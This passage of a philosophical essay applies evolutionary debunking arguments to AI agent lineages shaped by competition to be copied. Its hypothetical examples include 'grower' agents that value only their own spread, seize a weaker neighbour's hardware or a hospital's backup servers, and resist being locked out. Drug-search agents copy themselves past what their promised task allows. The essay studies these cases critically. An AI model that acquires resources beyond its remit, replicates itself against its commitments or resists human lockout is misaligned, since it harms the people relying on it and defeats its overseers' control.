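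For AI descendants, good lineage records might make such speculation unnecessary. They could show that agents in one lineage kept arriving at concern for animals by argument, even though they were copied less each time as a result, or that a sentence about kindness to animals had stayed in an old prompt because nobody got round to deleting it. In the second case, an agent would have reason to doubt its concern for deer, even though competition had not helped produce it.

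## Do third-factor replies assume what they need to prove?

Enoch starts from the claim that survival is good, and Brosnan from the claim that whatever promotes well-being is good. Debunkers object that selection may have caused these beliefs too. An agent that has reason to doubt all its evaluative beliefs seems to assume what it needs to prove if it uses one of them to show that the rest are reliable.

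### The charge of circularity

Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, imagines an alien species that lives much as humans do but stays out of huge areas of its planet. The aliens say these places are forbidden and think anyone can see this. Visiting scientists from Earth find large deposits of lead there and work out that the ground once held radioactive thorium. The radiation would have caused mutations in the aliens' eggs and sperm, so selection gave them an inborn aversion to these places, which they experience as a duty to stay away. Koon thinks once the aliens hear this, they are no longer justified in believing the places are forbidden.

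An alien philosopher could give a third-factor reply by claiming that it is wrong to enter places where there used to be thorium. The thorium would then explain both why her species thinks these places are forbidden and why they really are forbidden. Her reply has the same form as Enoch's, but it would convince only people who already believed in a duty to stay out of these places.

Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* quotes Street's verdict that assumptions like these are "trivially question-begging". Street made a similar charge in a 2008 reply to the philosopher David Copp. According to Schechter's *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, she was criticizing naturalists who use their own moral views to explain why their moral beliefs are reliable. *Moral lottery* (2011) reproduces a passage in which Street compares realists to someone who is sure she has won a lottery just because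 she entered it. Her point is that there are countless coherent systems of values, and realists think theirs is at least close to the true one, but when asked why, they can only repeat that it is.

Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, bases a later version of the charge on a rule about evidence that philosophers call the independence requirement. Koon argues that when we have evidence that some way of forming beliefs is unreliable, we can't use the beliefs it produces to show that it is reliable. Suppose Alex's colleague tells him that she has put a drug in his coffee that makes half the people who take it hallucinate geese. On his way home, he sees three geese in a field. He can't conclude that he isn't hallucinating just because he sees them. Koon compares people who break the requirement to an astrologer who relies on the stars to show that her horoscopes are reliable.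 Koon thinks that third-factor replies break it, since we find it plausible that goodness depends on well-being only because we have the moral intuition that well-being is good.

Epistemologists call a similar mistake bootstrapping. Suppose a driver has never tested her fuel gauge. Every day she reads it, believes it, and notes that it was right. After a year she has 365 apparent successes, but she would have just as many if the gauge were broken. A lineage that checks its moral beliefs against its own moral premise could make the same mistake, because its beliefs could pass the check just as often if the premise were false.

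Skarsaune partly escapes the charge, because his argument allows that pleasure may not usually be good. He needs to assume that pleasure is usually good only if he wants to conclude that our evolved beliefs tend to be true.

### The parallel with perception

Realists reply that we also have to use perception to defend perception. Vavova points out that we can test our eyes against our ears, but we can't test all our senses without relying on at least one of them. If we set aside everything we have learned through the senses, we lose all of science, including the theory of evolution.

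Vavova thinks Street's version of the argument relies on the principle that we can't rationally keep a belief unless we have a good reason, independent of the beliefs in doubt, to think it true. This principle would undermine all our beliefs, whether or not evolution influenced them.

Koon agrees that this principle is too strong and defends a weaker one, on which we lose our justification for trusting a source of beliefs only if the independent evidence suggests, on balance, that the source is unreliable. We therefore don't need independent evidence that it is reliable. Koon thinks we have no such evidence against our senses, and the best accounts of how eyes evolved imply that selection favoured accuracy.

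Schechter doubts that a principle of this kind protects the senses. Very many perceptual systems are possible, and most would produce false beliefs. If we set aside everything we know through perception, including how eyes evolved, this looks like a reason to think that our system is unreliable. A debunker could answer that a list of possible systems is no evidence about which one we have. But then a list of possible moralities is no evidence about our morality either, so besides Street's lottery, the debunker needs evidence that selection could easily have given us other values.

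In *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, Berker (2014) thinks Street's work contains two arguments. One depends on evolution, and Berker thinks realists can answer it fairly easily. The other raises the problem of how we can justify relying on our most basic faculties without using those same faculties, which is one of the hardest in philosophy. Berker argues that evolution adds little to this problem, and that giving up realism doesn't solve it.

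### Evidence of being mistaken

A debunker who wants to avoid general scepticism needs good independent reason to think that our moral beliefs are mistaken. Vavova argues, much as Sinclair does about belief pills, that such a reason is hard to find once we have set aside all our moral beliefs. The debunker would be comparing a list of the beliefs selection favoured with a blank list of moral truths. If the debunker lets us fill in a few obvious truths, such as that pain is bad, we can compare the lists, but then they partly match.

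Koon replies that a belief's origin can discredit it even if we know nothing about its subject. In Koon's example, a physicist gives Pete a clicking box and tells him it detects "morphic resonance fields", which Pete has never heard of. Pete then learns that the manufacturer built the box as a metronome and rejected it because it couldn't keep time. He should stop trusting it as a detector, even though he still doesn't know what a morphic resonance field is. Koon argues that things made for one purpose are useless for most others. The heart, for example, pumps blood but can't do arithmetic or keep off the rain. So if our moral sense evolved to promote cooperation, it probably doesn't detect moral truths.

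The obvious objection is that morality is largely about cooperation, as Sterelny and Fraser think. Koon answers that our only grounds for believing this are our moral intuitions, which the independence requirement bars us from using here. Koon adds that we should suspend judgement rather than assume that morality and cooperation are unrelated, and should give the idea that they are related no more weight than other ideas about what morality is like.

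The probability an agent gives to the theory that morality is about cooperation depends on how it counts the alternatives. An agent that lists ten theories, including this one, might give it a 10 per cent chance, while an agent that lists only "cooperation" and "something else" might give it 50 per cent. The independence requirement doesn't determine which list to use. Vavova's point therefore still has some force, because Koon's argument works only if the chance is low, and it is hard to justify a low chance without relying on some view about morality.

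Koon has another argument that assumes less. Suppose each pocket of a roulette wheel stands for a different set of beliefs about some subject, and the sets largely contradict one another. Most of the sets must then contain many false beliefs, whatever the subject is. So if a spin of the wheel determined your beliefs, they are probably unreliable. Koon thinks human moral instincts evolved similarly by chance. Chimpanzees and bonobos share 99.6 per cent of their genes, but chimpanzees are violent and patriarchal, while bonobos are much more peaceful and coalitions of females dominate their troops. The primatologist Richard Wrangham traces the difference to gorillas, which competed with chimpanzees for food on the north bank of the Congo but were absent from the south bank, where bonobos evolved.

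Vavova objects that we know roulette has nothing to do with, say, American history, but can't know that evolution has nothing to do with morality unless we assume something about morality. Koon answers that if the sets of values evolution could have given us contradict one another so much that most must be badly wrong, we needn't know which ones are wrong. This seems right, provided that evolution really could easily have given us very different values. Researchers could test this for AI lineages by rerunning the competition.

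However, Koon makes an exception for a few values that selection would favour in almost any conditions, such as avoiding one's own pain and caring for one's children. Among AI lineages, the value of growth would be a similar exception, because every competition to be copied rewards growth. The roulette argument therefore casts more doubt on a lineage's particular rules about agreements than on its love of growth, which will disappoint anyone who hoped to use it against power-valuing agents. (The metronome argument still applies to both.)

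### When a belief's origin matters

Koon's two papers explain fairly exactly when evidence about a belief's origin takes away its justification. Two conditions must hold. First, there must be good reason to think either that selection shaped the belief's source mainly for some purpose other than producing true beliefs on that subject, or that the source developed by chance and could easily have produced different beliefs. Second, no other, less doubtful source can confirm the belief. Beliefs we form by reading stay justified because they don't meet the second condition. People started reading too recently for selection to have had much effect on the skill, but we can check it by writing a note and asking a friend to read it aloud. Koon thinks nothing similar can confirm our moral beliefs, because no scientific observation could show that cruelty is wrong.

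Schechter doubts that there is any correct general principle here. A cause that has nothing to do with a belief's truth is often harmless. He once went online out of boredom and learned some facts about the red-spotted newt. His boredom had nothing to do with newts, but he has no reason to doubt what he learned. Making an exception for causes that lead us to new evidence faces two problems. Such causes can also lead us to collect evidence in a biased way, and other irrelevant causes improve our beliefs without giving us any new evidence. *Five Kinds of Epistemic Arguments Against Robust Moral Realism* gives the example of a relaxing shower that lets someone's mind wander until they solve a problem.

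Like Enoch, Schechter thinks the real challenge for realists is to explain why people are right about morality more often than chance would predict. Improbability alone doesn't make a fact need explaining. Most sequences of 20 coin tosses don't need an explanation, even though each has a probability of about one in a million. A hundred heads in a row would need one, and Schechter thinks reliable moral beliefs are more like that.

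Schechter argues that realists may use moral premises to answer the complaint that they can't explain why our moral beliefs are reliable. This complaint is that realists' views don't fit together, and people may use their own views to show that they do. Realists would be arguing in a circle only if they dismissed the problem by saying that our moral beliefs are reliable, so some explanation must exist. They have to supply the explanation. Schechter thinks a third-factor reply is the most promising way to do this, although none of the existing ones satisfies him.

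Whether these replies are circular depends on their purpose. A realist who wants to show that their beliefs are consistent with evolution may assume that well-being is good. Someone who has lost confidence in all their moral beliefs can't use this assumption to regain it, because the assumption is itself a moral belief. Koon thinks that evolution puts all of us in the second position. This conclusion relies on the independence requirement, which Koon admits is the least secure part of the argument. On a rival view, which Koon credits to Thomas Kelly, all our evidence counts, including our moral intuitions, and a strong enough intuition might outweigh what we learn about its origin.

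### Two lineages with the same argument

Suppose the traders argue that well-being is good and that competition favoured beliefs which left their partners better off. They conclude that competition tended to lead them to the truth. A rival lineage, the growers, argues that growth is good and that competition favoured beliefs which made lineages grow. The growers draw the same conclusion about themselves.

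Now suppose each lineage has 20 beliefs about how to act, and we count how many of them promote well-being and how many promote growth. Here are some made-up results:

| Standard | Traders' beliefs that meet it | Growers' beliefs that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes well-being | 14 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Promotes growth | 11 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Each lineage looks reliable by its own standard, and more reliable than its rival. The growers have the neater argument, because competition always rewards growth but rewards well-being only when satisfied partners can do something in return. If we judged third-factor replies by how closely their premises fit what selection rewards, the best reply would belong to agents that valued only their own spread.

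The two premises don't contradict each other, since well-being and growth could both be good. But the lineages disagree about what to do when they have to choose between the two. Suppose taking a weak neighbour's spare hardware would make the lineage larger and the neighbour miserable. The traders think they should leave it alone, the growers think they should take it, and they can't both be right. The growers could claim only that growth is *somewhat* good, which is all that Enoch claims for survival. That would remove the contradiction, but the growers would lose their defence of taking the hardware.

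One difference between the lineages may be that the traders are right, since most people think that well-being matters in itself and growth doesn't. Some philosophers would say that being right is enough to separate the traders from the growers, just as a sober person who sees geese knows they are there even though someone hallucinating would say the same thing. On this view, called externalism, whether information undermines a belief can depend on facts that the believer can't check. In *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, Klenk argues that Andrew Moon's defence of third-factor replies works only if externalism of this kind is true, and that even then it doesn't work for moral realism. Externalism also wouldn't help the agents much, since the growers would be just as confident that they were right.

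Traders and growers might also differ in what they can learn from experience. A trader that can feel pain may say it knows from experience that pain is bad for it. Growers have no quite comparable support for valuing growth. If they enjoy growing, their experience supports the claim that enjoyment is good, and enjoyment is part of well-being. This seems to give traders a real advantage if they can feel, but they can't learn from their own pain that anyone else's matters.

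### When each lineage learns about the other

Philosophers debate how much confidence we should lose when someone who seems as well placed to judge as we are disagrees with us. In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident, and that neither may dismiss the other's answer merely because it differs from their own. Schechter traces the independence requirement to work by Christensen and Adam Elga on cases like this.

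Suppose the traders and the growers are equally intelligent, know the same facts, and defend themselves with the same form of argument. Each can say that the other is wrong about what matters, but that is what they disagree about. If they set that disagreement aside and find no other reason to favour either side, neither should be more than 50 per cent confident that it is right about the neighbour's hardware. With ten lineages giving incompatible answers, the limit would be 10 per cent. This is Koon's roulette argument again, with actual lineages in place of the wheel's pockets.

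People who use perception to defend perception are in a better position, because they rarely meet others whose senses work just as smoothly but show them a completely different world. If they met such people often, their checks would be less reassuring.

The traders could reply that the growers are not their equals. Elga points out that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so each side thinks the other is a worse judge of the issue. The traders might likewise say that the growers are wrong about promises, cruelty and theft, and the growers could say the same about the traders. But if both lineages set aside everything they disagree about, they may have too little left to judge whether they are equals. The independence requirement would then not settle whether they are, and the figure of 50 per cent would be unjustified. Disagreement would still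 show the traders that an agent can be intelligent, well informed and consistent without accepting their premise. This counts against the hope that any sufficiently good reasoner would see that the premise is true.

The growers may not have to exist for the traders to have reason to worry. If the growers died out last year, what the traders know about them should presumably be just as worrying. If nobody ever built the growers, but a slightly different market would have produced them, the traders still have some reason to worry, because they could easily have been growers themselves. A lineage that we can imagine, but that no likely competition would produce, is much less of a threat, for the same reason that imaginary perceptual systems don't make us distrust our eyes.

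### Human observers

Humans can also argue that well-being is good and that competition led the traders towards this truth, but their premise doesn't come from competition between AI agents. They are like a driver who checks her fuel gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank. In Koon's terms, human moral judgement could be the other source that either confirms the agents' beliefs or fails to confirm them.

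The agents can fail such a check. From the table, human observers would find that 14 of the traders' 20 beliefs promote well-being but only 5 of the growers' do. If the traders had also scored 5, the observers would have found that too. They could also work out that the traders' beliefs are likely to be wrong where the beings who lose out can't respond. So the reply lets human observers tell the lineages apart, but it doesn't let the agents do so when each lineage uses its own premise.

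The observers' conclusion still depends on whether well-being really is good. Natural selection influenced human values as well, so a debunker can ask the same question about the observers. The traders' agreement wouldn't help answer it if they learned to value well-being from human writing, because their agreement then wouldn't be an independent check on human values.

The check also limits what the observers could learn. Suppose the growers are right that growth matters more than well-being. Every time the growers were right and humans were wrong, observers using the check would record an error by the growers. The observers could learn from the agents that some unfamiliar policy promotes well-being, but not that they had been wrong to care so much about well-being.

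An AI descendant might be able to make the same kind of check if its lineage records showed that its ancestors got the belief that well-being is good from human writing, and that competition never altered that belief. But the growers might find that they too inherited their premise from human writing, since many people have praised growth. Both lineages would then need a reason to trust some human writers over others.

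## What if moral truth depends on the valuer's own attitudes?

The traders and the growers can't both be right about the weak neighbour's hardware if a single moral truth holds for both. Street thinks there is no such truth. In 2006 she gave constructivism as an example of a view that escapes her Darwinian dilemma, and she defended it in later papers. On this view, what an agent has reason to do depends on the agent's own values, wherever those came from.

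### Starting values

Breaking a bone is bad and evolution led us to think so, which can hardly be a coincidence. On the tracking account, broken bones were bad before anyone thought so, and selection favoured ancestors who noticed this. Street reverses the order. "Before life began, nothing was valuable," she writes. On her account, selection gave us an aversion to broken bones, and they are bad for us because that aversion holds up when we examine it against our other values.

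On this view, people can still be wrong. Suppose someone thinks they have a reason to treat people worse for being outsiders. Street's constructivist counts this judgement as a mistake if the person who holds it would abandon it after bringing all their judgements into line with one another, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

*A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025) repeats Street's example of two simple organisms, one that values only its survival and one that values only its death. Neither value is a mistake, because neither organism has a second value to test it against. But if both find a poisonous plant, the first has a reason to avoid it and the second has a reason to eat it, whether or not they know it is poisonous.

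If Street is right, competition gives AI descendants their starting values without distorting their view of moral truth. "We should keep agreements" could be true for the traders and "we should grow" for the growers. An agent that read its lineage records would ask whether a value survives the agent's own reflection, and wouldn't need to ask whether the market was a good guide to moral truth. Values that spread by luck could pass this test just as well, since it doesn't depend on how the agent got them.

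### A preference that fails the test

Suppose some agents search for new drugs for a hospital. They have inherited the belief that they should copy themselves whenever they can. The belief is common because earlier agents that held it left more copies. The agents also care about the hospital's patients, and they have promised to finish a search within 60 days. The search takes 24,000 hours of computing time. The agents share 1,000 hours a day, and each copy uses 10 of those just to stay running. Twenty copies are enough to do the work.

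| Copies | Hours left for the search each day | Days to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 800 | 30 |
| 40 | 600 | 40 |
| 60 | 400 | 60 |
| 80 | 200 | 120 |
| 100 | 0 | Never |

Street thinks that part of judging that you must do something is accepting the means necessary to do it. In Greif's illustration, Joe says he absolutely must be home by midnight and knows that the last train is the only way to get there, but sees no reason to catch it. On Street's view, Joe isn't really judging that he must get home. Similarly, because the agents will break their promise if there is a sixty-first copy, an agent that judges it must finish on time has a reason to stop at 60.

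The agent also thinks it has a reason to make the next copy, so one judgement has to give way. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout on Street's view, discusses a similar conflict. Beth thinks she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chilli and conclusive reason to live a long life, but the chilli contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. According to Street, the judgement that is more deeply Beth's own prevails, which depends on how strongly she holds each one and how central it is to her values.

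For the drug-search agents, the promise is connected to their honesty and their concern for patients, while the urge to copy supports nothing else they care about. The belief that they should copy themselves whenever they can is therefore false for them, even if no agent has ever worked out the running costs or felt any conflict.

For agents that cared about copying more deeply than about anything else, reflection would instead count against the promise. Competition can change how deeply agents hold their values. Agents with slightly less concern for patients would make slightly more copies, until later generations had no such concern left to conflict with the copying. At the extreme, which Hendrycks calls fitness convergence, agents value only their own spread, and like the organism that values only its death, they can't be wrong about it. Long competition could therefore make the surviving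 values safer under Street's test, by removing every value that would have counted against them. This seems to me a more serious worry about using the view here than the familiar one about relativism, because the test is least able to find fault with the values that competition has changed most.

Greif doubts that the test can identify this kind of mistake. Street describes Alex, who enjoys smoking but also has projects planned for his seventies, and says Alex may be underestimating how much his future health matters to him. Greif asks what happens if Alex understands all this, says "To hell with it!" and goes on smoking. Alex may have misjudged his values, or he may have changed them, in which case he is making no mistake. Greif thinks constructivism gives us no way to tell which has happened.

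The same question arises if a drug-search agent knowingly makes the sixty-first copy. Developers could at least gather better evidence than Alex's friends can. They could give 50 other choices between copying itself and helping patients to both the agent and a saved version from the day before. If both versions put patients first nearly every time, the extra copy looks like a lapse. If only the earlier version does, the agent's values have probably changed.

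A change of values can begin with a mistake. Suppose one agent misreads its records, wrongly concludes that its concern for patients conflicts with its deeper values, and deletes that concern. Rapid copying may then be right for that agent and for every exact copy that inherits the edit, of which there could be a million. Greif objects that it is hard to take our reasons seriously if they can depend on our errors in this way.

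### Coherent but cruel

Critics often object that constructivism permits too much. Their usual example is an "ideally coherent Caligula", who enjoys torturing people, knows all the relevant facts and has no other values that conflict with torture. Greif points out that constructivism implies Caligula has most reason to torture, and so acts rightly. Katzke reports Derek Parfit's even stronger charge that constructivism entails nihilism. The legal theorist Ronald Dworkin thought realism was more plausible even if it couldn't answer Street, because only realism supports the conviction that torture is wrong always and everywhere.

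Street accepts that such characters are possible. In a 2009 paper, she defended one of Parfit's examples, a man who cares about all his pleasures and pains except those on future Tuesdays. He would schedule an agonising operation for a Tuesday if that spared him pain on other days. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, a reply from the same year, discusses her point that if his preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are effectively at war.

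With software, the two sides could be separate agents. Suppose an agent assigns all its most unpleasant work to copies that will run on Tuesday, and each copy starts to mind when Tuesday comes. On Street's view, the first agent may have good reason to assign the work and the copies may have good reason to refuse it. Further reflection need not bring them closer to agreement, because they would be reflecting on different values.

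*Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a summary of a later article by Street, lists four answers she gives to the objection about Caligula:

1. Hardly any real person's values would fit together as perfectly as his.
2. If we could imagine him in full detail, his reasons might seem less strange.
3. His having a reason to torture gives us no reason to join in, and we can still condemn him.
4. We would be within our rights to stop him.

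The first answer is less reassuring about AI agents than about humans. A cruel human usually has affections, loyalties or a sense of fairness that conflict with the cruelty. Developers can build an agent with far fewer values, and competition can remove those that put the agent at a disadvantage. The second answer might make it easier to understand the takers, who seize their neighbours' hardware, but it is unlikely to make anyone less troubled that they shut down 100 neighbours. The third and fourth answers matter most, and they apply to software as well as they do to Caligula.

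Kantian constructivists, by contrast, think some values, such as respect for human dignity, are a necessary part of being an agent that acts for reasons, so a fully coherent Caligula is impossible. If they are right, the takers are mistaken by their own standards, however long competition has shaped them. But Kantians would have to show that merely acting for reasons commits an agent to respecting its neighbours, and Street, whose constructivism follows Hume, denies that it commits an agent to any particular value.

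### Could debunkers target constructivism too?

Dale and Saad give two reasons to doubt that constructivist views like Street's protect values from debunking. The first is that constructivism is itself a belief. Constructivists think moral truths depend on attitudes, but they don't usually think *constructivism* is true only for people with the right attitudes. A debunker can therefore ask whether evolution led them to believe it for reasons unrelated to its truth.

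Street answers a version of this objection in a note to her 2006 paper. She imagines an alien investigator who understands what values are but whose own values are completely different from ours. The alien could still become a constructivist by considering the same arguments, including the Darwinian dilemma. If so, the case for constructivism doesn't rely on human values about how to act. Street assumes the alien shares our standards for what to believe, and she admits this complicates her answer, because she thinks her dilemma also extends to those standards.

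The seminar handout also objects that this answer relies on a further judgement, that an agent's deepest values settle what it ought to do. Even if everyone who values anything accepts the necessary means, the alien might give priority to its newest values instead. Street replies that she is only identifying whose reasons are in question, since an agent is, in an important sense, its deepest values. The handout counters that tying an agent's reasons to its identity is already a substantive view about reasons.

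AI descendants might come to accept constructivism because it was useful. An agent that believes its values don't have to match any independent moral truth can spend less time doubting them and more time working. If such agents were copied more, constructivism would spread whether or not it was true. Their agreement would then be poor evidence for it, though this wouldn't weaken the arguments for it.

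Dale and Saad's other point applies even if constructivism is true. They imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong, but who would give up this belief if they knew all the facts, including facts about how it evolved. Evidence about its evolution is then evidence that the belief is false for them, because its origins affect what they would accept on reflection.

For example, an agent might love holding people's attention and also strongly object to anyone shaping its values for profit. If it learns from its records that marketers kept its ancestors because they held customers' attention longest, it may reject that value. Another agent with the same history but no such objection could read the same records and keep the value. So lineage records could debunk a value for one agent but not for another.

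Records might also matter to the growers if they are realists who care about growing only because they believe growth is good whatever anyone thinks. Street argues that no one would remain a realist after full reflection, because anyone who asks where their values came from runs into her dilemma. If she is right, these growers would have to give up their belief, and with it their reason for wanting to grow. This would not affect growers whose desire to grow didn't depend on such a belief.

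### What human observers could still say

Suppose the growers have reflected fully and still think they should take over a hospital's backup servers. If Street is right, humans would be mistaken to tell them they had overlooked a moral truth. But humans' reasons depend on their own values, so if they care about the patients, and still do after full reflection, they have a reason to lock the growers out. They can also condemn the growers, as Street thinks we can condemn Caligula, without claiming that the growers have made a mistake.

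Greif argues that constructivism makes it hard to judge anyone whose values are very different from ours, including our own past and future selves. His example is a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who now regrets joining. If nothing the man valued at the time counted against joining, constructivism implies that he had no conclusive reason to stay out, so Greif thinks he can't be right to regret it. Greif adds that we couldn't correctly judge whether to become someone very different.

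The second claim seems too strong. An agent that cares about patients can't say that its descendants will be mistaken if they stop caring. But the agent decides now whether to release a successor that might stop caring, and its present values give it a reason not to. Human developers' present values likewise give them a reason to prevent a lineage from coming to hold certain values, without their having to show that those values would be false.

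However, humans would lose the realist's hope that the growers will eventually see what is wrong with taking the servers. A constructivist has no reason to expect this if the growers' values are coherent, and has to admit that the growers may have equally good reason to resist being locked out. Argument is more likely to work earlier, while the agents still care about patients as well as copying. A human could then show them that making the sixty-first copy would be wrong by their own standards, because it would delay the drug search.

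## Does the argument count equally against human values?

Humans who lock the growers out of a hospital's servers act out of concern for the patients. Natural selection helped produce that concern, much as competition between agents produced the growers' love of growth. If a history of selection is enough to make the growers' belief unjustified, the belief that patients matter seems unjustified too, and the growers could raise a similar objection against humans.

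### What humans would lose

The symmetry takes less away from humans than it first seems to, because calling a belief unjustified is different from calling it false. To argue that the growers' belief has lost its support, an observer needs a history of the lineage and some view about evidence, but no view about well-being. Someone with no moral beliefs left could make that argument. They could not go on to say that taking the servers is wrong. (If the debunker's doubts extend to standards of evidence, as Street thinks hers do, even the first step is in trouble.)

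Dale and Saad consider what a sweeping debunking argument would mean for AI developers. In the "Ambitious" version they imagine, evolution has left all human values deeply and irremediably mistaken. Developers then couldn't make even a reasonable guess about which values to give an AI system. Telling the system to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, wouldn't help, because deciding that it should do so is itself a value judgement. By the same reasoning, an argument that left humans with no reason to resist the growers would also leave them with no reason to step aside.

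Dale and Saad think that global arguments like this are probably the least plausible kind, since it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to give up so many beliefs at once. A more modest argument treats humans and AI descendants differently. AI descendants get their first values from people, and competition then changes them. In the earlier model of truth and copying, founders were right 70 per cent of the time, and long competition lowered this to about 50 per cent. If founders had been right only half the time, competition would not have changed the figure.

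So unsupervised competition makes the descendants' values less reliable than human values if, and only if, human values were better than chance. Someone who thinks evolution damaged human moral judgement without destroying it therefore has a reason to trust that judgement over the values such a market produces. This holds only on average, and a particular agent might have reasoned its way to better values.

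### Comparing the two histories

Boudry and Friederich point out that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian, so selection might have affected human values less than it will affect the agents'. Suppose a moral tendency began in 1 per cent of people and gave them 0.1 per cent more surviving children than others. Under the equation for differential copying, the tendency would take 4,598 generations, or about 115,000 years, to reach a majority. The agents' belief with a 10 per cent advantage took only 49 generations, or seven weeks if the agents copy themselves daily. But both would have become common for a reason unrelated to their truth, so the slower spread of the human tendency doesn't by itself answer the debunking argument.

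Weak selection leaves more room for other influences on our values. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay on AI goals, points out that humans use contraception, build monasteries, and care about abstract mathematics, animal welfare and dead strangers. It is hard to explain all of this as a way of having more children. Still, an influence other than natural selection improves our values only if it is a better guide to the truth.

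Reasoning may have done less to shape human values than people like to think. The economist Robin Hanson worries in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024) that rapid changes in cultural norms are "not mostly driven by reason". *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives the example of polygamy in the Mormon Church. The US government put intense pressure on the Church to end polygamy, and in 1890 the Church's president received a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. The essay adds that modern values might be much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. People brought up with modern values naturally think that history has been moving in the right direction.

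AI descendants could do far more reasoning than humans have done, so the comparison may favour the agents on this point. Forethought thinks AI will very likely become better at ethical reasoning than any human, and that each person will be able to run billions of simulated processes of reflection. Humans have the advantage that natural selection can't directly remove an unprofitable moral conclusion, whereas competition between copied agents can. Societies can still punish people for their moral conclusions, as happened to the Mormons.

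Human ancestors also had to raise children who were helpless for years, which may have favored kindness, and a software market may have no equivalent. But a market full of repeat customers could still easily be gentler than natural selection, which Boudry and Friederich describe as brutally competitive and tending to make creatures selfish and aggressive. Human concern also has large gaps. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and Forethought notes that chickens can't strike or protest, as human groups did when they fought for better treatment.

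An environment that rewarded care is a better guide to moral truth only if care is good. If the debunker grants that it is, the history of human childcare supports some human values, but a history of mutually beneficial trade supports the traders' values in the same way. The distinction is therefore between caring and uncaring lineages, whether biological or artificial.

### Which values should people give to AI?

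Dale and Saad's own question comes before any competition between agents. Developers want AI systems to act on an appropriate set of values, which is known as the alignment problem. Part of the problem is technical, and part is deciding which values are appropriate. Many technical proposals assume that the answer is human preferences. Dale and Saad argue that debunking arguments matter whichever answer developers choose:

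| What the AI should follow | What a debunking argument could change |
|---|---|
| A moral principle, such as benefiting all sentient beings | Whether the principle stays on the list, how much weight it gets, and whether a rival that people had dismissed deserves another look |
| Human preferences | What people would want on reflection, if they want AI to consider evidence about where their preferences came from |
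| The result of a vote or another procedure | How people vote, whose preferences count, and which procedure seems fair |

Debunking therefore removes some candidate values, but it can also let values back in. Dale and Saad imagine that people leave digital minds out of such a procedure because of a bias against them. If that bias came from the kinds of cooperation available to our ancestors, and not from insight into the moral status of digital minds, there may be no good reason to leave them out. Debunking a human value could then give the growers a vote. But Dale and Saad also suggest excluding the preferences of people whose debunked beliefs about insiders and outsiders have thoroughly shaped what they want. A critic of the growers could ask that preferences shaped by competition be excluded too.

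Even an unsound argument can affect this decision. Dale and Saad describe an engineer whose values are correct but whose evidence misleadingly suggests that the Ambitious argument succeeds. Intuitively, she shouldn't simply build her values into the system.

The argument can have a large effect even on someone who doubts it. Suppose a developer is 90 per cent sure that the suffering of digital workers doesn't matter. She then hears the argument that evolution would have given people this belief whether or not it was true. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the argument is sound, and that if it is, she should be only 50 per cent sure. Her confidence should fall to 78 per cent, which leaves a 22 per cent chance that the suffering matters, up from 10 per cent. If protecting the workers loses 1 unit of value but gains 6 if their suffering matters, the expected gain rises from 0.6 to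 1.32, which is more than the 1 unit lost. She should now protect them, although she still thinks that the argument is probably unsound and that their suffering probably doesn't matter.

This calculation treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather, and it needs a common unit for comparing what is at stake on different moral theories. There is no agreed way to find one. Under a rival rule, My Favourite Theory, people should act on whichever theory they find most credible, so the developer would change nothing. On another view, what she should do doesn't depend on her evidence. Dale and Saad object that both alternatives can ignore how much is at stake.

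### A parliament of AI systems

AI systems will also encounter debunking arguments, and Dale and Saad doubt that developers can prevent this, because the premises are scattered across huge datasets. A system that discovered someone had hidden them might infer that the arguments gave it good reason to change its values. Training a system to accept only good debunking arguments is risky too. The system might learn to reject favouritism towards one's own species because that attitude comes from tribalism, and then reject special concern for friends and family for the same reason.

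They therefore want AI systems to err on the side of changing their values too little. People may be able to correct a system that wrongly keeps a value, but if it wrongly stops valuing human life, there may be nobody left to correct it.

They propose giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks rather than to any single system. The parliament acts only when a large share of its members agree. In their toy example, developers fine-tune three copies of GPT-4, perhaps as a utilitarian, a deontologist (who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results) and a defender of common-sense morality. The developers then show the members made-up evidence that the belief that premature death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected to moral truth. The members vote on whether to kill a human, who doesn't really exist, in return for a slightly larger budget. The parliament passes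 the test if at least one member votes no.

How well this protects against bad arguments depends on whether the members make different mistakes. Suppose a bad argument has a 10 per cent chance of fooling each member. If their errors are independent, it fools all three only once in 1,000 times. But three copies of one model will share some weaknesses. If a shared flaw has a 5 per cent chance of misleading all three, the parliament fails at least once in 20 times, however different their assigned philosophies are. Dale and Saad suggest also varying the members' training data and architecture. This seems much more promising than assigning three philosophies to one model.

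They admit that the proposal suits only situations where waiting is fairly safe, which rules out combat and motorway driving. It may also rule out some moral emergencies. If digital workers are suffering because humans wrongly think they don't matter, a parliament that can't agree lets the suffering continue. Caution protects whichever values the system starts with, and those will mostly be human ones. Protecting them may be sensible because some mistakes are irreversible, but that isn't evidence that human values are more likely to be true.

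### Does survival count in a value's favour?

Some writers would instead count survival under competition in a value's favour. Hanson thinks progress depends on cultures copying useful habits and on selection removing bad ones. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as writing that humanity's "superpower is just natural selection" applied to people's ability to copy one another's behaviour. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises a 2024 talk in which he said this process was failing, because there are far fewer separate cultures than there were and less war and famine to eliminate the ones that work badly. Norms can then drift in directions that make a culture less able to last.

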